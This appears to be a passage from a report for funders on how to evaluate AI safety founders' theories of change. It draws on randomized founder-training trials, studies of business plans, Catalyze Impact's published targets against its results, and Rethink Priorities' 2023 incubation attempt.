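A reviewer can start by asking what changed because the founders wrote the theory down. After drawing its diagram, the Happier Lives Institute surveyed some of the people it hoped to influence about their concerns with measures of subjective well-being, and it based its research agenda on their replies. Writing a theory changed less at Charity Entrepreneurship, where it mainly strengthened the organization's belief in outside evaluations it had already planned.

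A reviewer should also ask what the founders learned that made them change the plan, because founders can change a plan to attract funding. Two of the Swedish founders wanted to build a web portal for students at their university. An incubator manager encouraged them to cover the whole country to attract venture capital, and they wrote a plan they knew was exaggerated. They later called it "delusions of grandeur".

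Reviewers should next ask what the founders would see if a particular link were false, and by when. If the link is "a company signs within eight weeks", the founders will know by the deadline whether it held, but almost no result would show that "our report raises awareness" is false. Convergence Analysis, a research group, left the arrows out of its diagram because there were so many connections between its activities and outcomes. That keeps the diagram readable, but readers can't check whether a particular link held. In AI safety the final link will almost never fail visibly, so reviewers should look at how early in the chain the first visible failure could come.

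A dated revision is easy to check but also easy to fake. TASO, which works on evaluation in UK higher education, offers a free builder that stores successive versions, and any shared document does much the same, but a new date only shows that somebody saved the file. A revision is more convincing if it lowers a probability or removes a link, and records the event that prompted the change. Founders who haven't launched won't have much history, so a reviewer can ask for the draft from before they talked to critics. With an older organization, the reviewer can pick an event that should have mattered, like the release of a rival tool, and check whether the theory changed in the following weeks.

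Finally, the doubtful links should determine the order of spending. Founders should check a doubtful link first, as the deception researchers do with their meetings, and only then pay for the work that depends on it. The weakest link doesn't have to get the biggest share of the budget. Mehta regretted being too frugal early on, and wished that the money had gone into the RE-Bench experiments six to ten months sooner, with no platform-building at all.

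A funder can enforce that order by paying the second part of the grant only after the link has been shown to hold. Charity Entrepreneurship mentions a stricter policy, in which a foundation funds only organizations that commit to shutting down if their measured cost-effectiveness falls below a set threshold. Few AI safety groups could measure their cost-effectiveness, but the researchers could promise to shut down if no company has run their test by an agreed date.

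## Evidence on whether writing it first helps

The most relevant experiments involved startups in Italy and Britain, mostly service businesses. None of the firms worked on AI safety, but researchers could compare the earnings of those whose founders had learned to state and test a theory with the earnings of those whose founders hadn't. AI safety incubators have also published results, but without a comparison group.

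### The founder-training trials

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) describes the first trial, which involved 116 Italian startups. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea is feasible. Instructors taught a randomly chosen group to predict how their ideas would perform and then test those predictions rigorously. The other founders followed their intuitions.

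*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three more trials, bringing the total to 759 firms. Both groups of founders learned to fill in a business model canvas, a one-page chart of a firm's customers, partners, costs and other basics. Only the treatment group had to explain how the parts of the chart were connected, why they would create value for customers, and which testable predictions followed. The trials therefore compared founders who treated their chart as a set of claims that might be false with founders who could use it however they liked. This is close to the difference between a theory of change that is put to use and one written as a formality. Because both groups learned to make the chart, the trials didn't compare planning with no planning.

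One trained founder in London sold consumer electronics. He theorized that customers know little about technology and only want their particular problem solved, so he should advertise solutions instead of products. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for specific devices. Those cards sold much better than the ones he advertised as products, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

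Research assistants phoned the founders about once every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. Over that time, 34% of the firms gave up their project. The training raised the share that gave up by 9.8 percentage points. The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Effect on the share that stopped | Effect on average revenue |
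|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (p = 0.65) | +€10,799 (p = 0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (p = 0.04) | +€1,517 (p = 0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (p = 0.08) | +€3,254 (p = 0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (p = 0.04) | +€12,228 (p = 0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (p = 0.001) | +€6,999 (p = 0.03) |

The training also affected how founders changed their ideas. In the first trial, 49% of trained founders switched to a different idea at least once within nine months, compared with 21% of the others, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's database of such trials. In the larger sample, training had no clear effect on the total number of major changes (changes to what the firm offered or to whom), but it made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two.

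The revenue result is the weakest of the three. Many firms earned nothing, and one earned €1.49 million. If that firm was in the trained group, it would account for more than half of the €7,000 difference. In the first trial, trained firms earned more on average but were no more likely than the others to earn any revenue. The Innovation Growth Lab reports the same pattern for a later trial by the same team.

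Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with a model in which a founder estimates the chance that the current idea will succeed and commits to it if the chance is above some threshold. Otherwise, the founder considers the next idea, switches if that one looks likely to clear the threshold, and stops if it doesn't. A theory could help founders rank their ideas and try the best ones first, which on its own would lead fewer of them to stop. But a theory could also make founders more aware that they might be wrong, which would raise the threshold and lead more of them to stop. Since more of them did stop, Camuffo and colleagues conclude that doubt affected that decision more than better ranking did. The trials didn't test this explanation directly.

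They also treat stopping as a benefit, because it frees money and time for something better. Nobody knows what the abandoned projects would have earned. The trained group had higher average revenue even with the firms that stopped included, which is somewhat reassuring, because the average would probably have fallen if the training had mainly persuaded people to drop good ideas.

An incubator can probably expect only a small effect from a single workshop on theories of change. Research assistants scored how scientifically each founder made decisions, on a scale from 0 to 5. A full training program, with feedback from experienced mentors, raised the score by about 0.3 from an average near 2.2. Three of the four researchers behind the first trial also worked on the later ones, so replication by another team would be useful.

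### Studies of written business plans

A business plan is closer than a training program to the document that funders ask for, but studies of planning provide weaker evidence of cause and effect. Delmar and Shane (2003), in *Does business planning facilitate the development of new ventures?*, followed 223 new Swedish ventures and linked planning to a lower chance of disbanding. Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010), in *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, pooled earlier studies of small firms and found that planning helps overall, though the relationship depends on how new the firm is and on the culture around it.

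The effect of planning is hard to measure because founders choose whether to plan. Greene and Hopp (2017), in *Are formal planners more likely to achieve new venture viability?*, found that founders were more likely to write a plan if they were better educated, wanted to grow or innovate, or needed outside money. Some of these founders might have done better even without a plan. Greene and Hopp therefore used data on 1,088 people to match founders who wrote plans with similar founders who didn't, and still found that the planners were more likely to end up with a viable venture. But matching can only remove measured differences. If determined people are more likely both to finish a plan and to keep a firm going, the comparison will overstate the effect of planning.

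Researchers also disagree about the Swedish evidence. In *Data replication and extension*, Honig and Samuelsson (2014) used data on 623 ventures from 1998 to 2010 to re-examine earlier published work, and stressed how much the choice of sample matters. Delmar (2015) replied in *A Response to Honig and Samuelsson (2014)* that most of their claims about his paper with Shane were incorrect.

The planning studies and the training trials use nearly opposite measures of success. Delmar and Shane count a venture's survival as evidence that planning helps, whereas Camuffo and colleagues count giving up a weak idea as evidence that the training helps. For AI safety organizations, survival is the worse measure, because donors can keep an ineffective group going for years. A founder who decides not to launch because of their theory of change would look like a failure in the planning studies, even though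 that decision may have saved a funder several hundred thousand dollars.

Planning may also make founders more confident. IESE's *The power of planning for entrepreneurs* (2015) describes a study by Brian McCann and Govert Vroom, based on a large US survey. The study found that planning builds entrepreneurs' belief in themselves and helps them judge their chances more accurately. These effects can conflict, and a founder with a poor idea needs the accuracy more than the confidence, so it probably matters whether the planning includes a serious attempt to find flaws in the idea.

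Whether people who read a plan can pick the good projects is a separate question. Spina (2020), in *Entrepreneurship in the Making*, studied project descriptions on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and found that backers valued accounts of experiments, especially from first-time entrepreneurs. So founders without a track record may benefit from telling funders what they have tested. But backers could value such accounts without being any better at choosing projects that work.

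### What carries over without revenue

The trials are most informative about the early links in an AI safety theory of change. The electronics seller in London learned from his sales whether his claim about his customers was true. The researchers with the deception tests can check an early link in a similar way, by asking companies to sign an agreement, but they have no comparable test for their last link.

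The threshold model suggests that founders who learn to doubt their theory will demand more evidence before they commit. In a business they can usually get it by running another test or looking at sales. If no evidence is available, the doubt would still make them stop more often, but it couldn't help them tell good projects from bad ones. An AI safety founder should therefore take a refusal from the intended user much more seriously than general uncertainty about whether evaluations reduce risk. That uncertainty applies to every group doing similar work, and a funder can allow for it when deciding how much to spend on evaluations as a whole.

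Changing direction is also riskier without revenue. A startup that switches to a product more people will pay for moves closer to what its owners want, but a safety group that switches to a test more companies will accept may move further from its goal. Companies may prefer the new test because every model passes it, for instance. After each change, the founders need to recheck the later links in their theory of change, even though they can only check them by argument.

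### Catalyze's targets and results

Catalyze Impact published its theory of change and six targets before its pilot. It asked for $635,000 to host up to 20 people in London. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and was planning an adjusted version. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025, partly online. In a later update on Manifund, it mostly used different measures from the ones it had proposed.

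| Target before the pilot | Figure in the results update |
|---|---|
| At least 8 researchers and 8 entrepreneurs take part | 11 organizations, with no breakdown of participants |
| At least 30% of the organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | Seed funding for three highlighted organizations: nearly $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 |
| Good research within two years, such as four papers at top machine learning conferences | None |
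| Over 80% of graduates would recommend the program | 85% of participants called the in-person phase at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done |
| At least three in five participants find a co-founder they still work with four months later | None |
| Participants each meet 20 people, on average, whom they could ask for a favor | None |

This evidence doesn't show that Catalyze missed the funding target. Four of the 11 organizations would have to meet it to reach 30 percent, and the three that Catalyze highlighted had raised about $315,000 between them. But less than a year had passed since the program ended, and the update doesn't give totals for the other organizations. The target may also have been a poor fit for the groups that joined, since at least seven of the 11 were looking for less than $1 million, according to Catalyze's announcement of its first cohort.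 The two years allowed for research papers don't end until early 2027.

The co-founder target looks more doubtful. The announcement lists only one founder for at least seven of the organizations, although matching people with co-founders was a main purpose of the program. Even the count of 11 is a little uncertain, because the announcement lists Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau under separate organizations, while the update describes them as co-founders of one, Coordinal Research.

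Participants estimated that the program had sped up their founding by about 11 months on average. They couldn't observe how long it would have taken without the program, and at least some were presumably grateful to the people asking. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the organizations would have existed anyway. TamperSec, which builds tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware, had been working full-time since September 2024, before the pilot began, and had support from three other programs and funders. Mehta, on the other hand, couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze, though Coordinal was dormant by the spring of 2026.

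The gap between the targets and the update has reasonable explanations. Catalyze was reporting on a grant of only about $16,000, most of which had paid salaries before the pilot had funding. Still, an outsider can see what is missing only because Catalyze wrote its targets in advance and made them public. Other founders could make the comparison easier by copying every original target into each update and marking it as met, missed, too early to judge or not measured.

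### Rethink Priorities' attempt in 2023

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, tried writing the case for a project before finding its founders. A team there collected about 300 ideas for reducing existential risk from AI, seriously considered 19 of them, and wrote memos on the ones that seemed good enough to launch. It then searched for founders for four of them. By December 2023 the team expected one external launch, a project to prepare university students for careers in US policy, with about $65,000 to start. The team was also running an AI advocacy project itself.

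This took several people a combined two and a half years or so of full-time work between April and December. Ben Snodin, who led the team, estimated very roughly that five full-time staff with similar skills would launch two projects a year. The one external launch was due in early January, a couple of months later than planned. By then the team had decided to stop making incubation its default approach.

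Snodin's main reasons for the change were that funding was much harder to get than the team had expected, strong founders were scarcer, and AI projects were harder to incubate than other kinds because founders needed a lot of specialist knowledge and would get little quick feedback. These reasons had little to do with the quality of the memos. (Funding has become easier to get since then, as Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind shows.) The team also kept finding ideas, such as a new research agenda, that an existing group could take on. Founders writing a theory of change can easily miss this, because a convincing chain from an activity to lower risk doesn't show that the activity needs a new organization.

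Snodin also came to doubt the team's method of choosing among the ideas, which was to score them on several weighted factors, much as Mehta did before founding Coordinal. Snodin thought, with fairly low confidence, that it would have been better to find out what the central people in AI risk believed and really understand why. Another option was to build knowledge and contacts in one area, such as US policy, before looking at specific projects. At least once, the team had investigated an apparent gap fairly thoroughly before discovering that several others were already working on it.

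Many of the central people know each other and may share the same blind spots, but a founder can ask them who is already working on a problem without adopting their views on what matters most.
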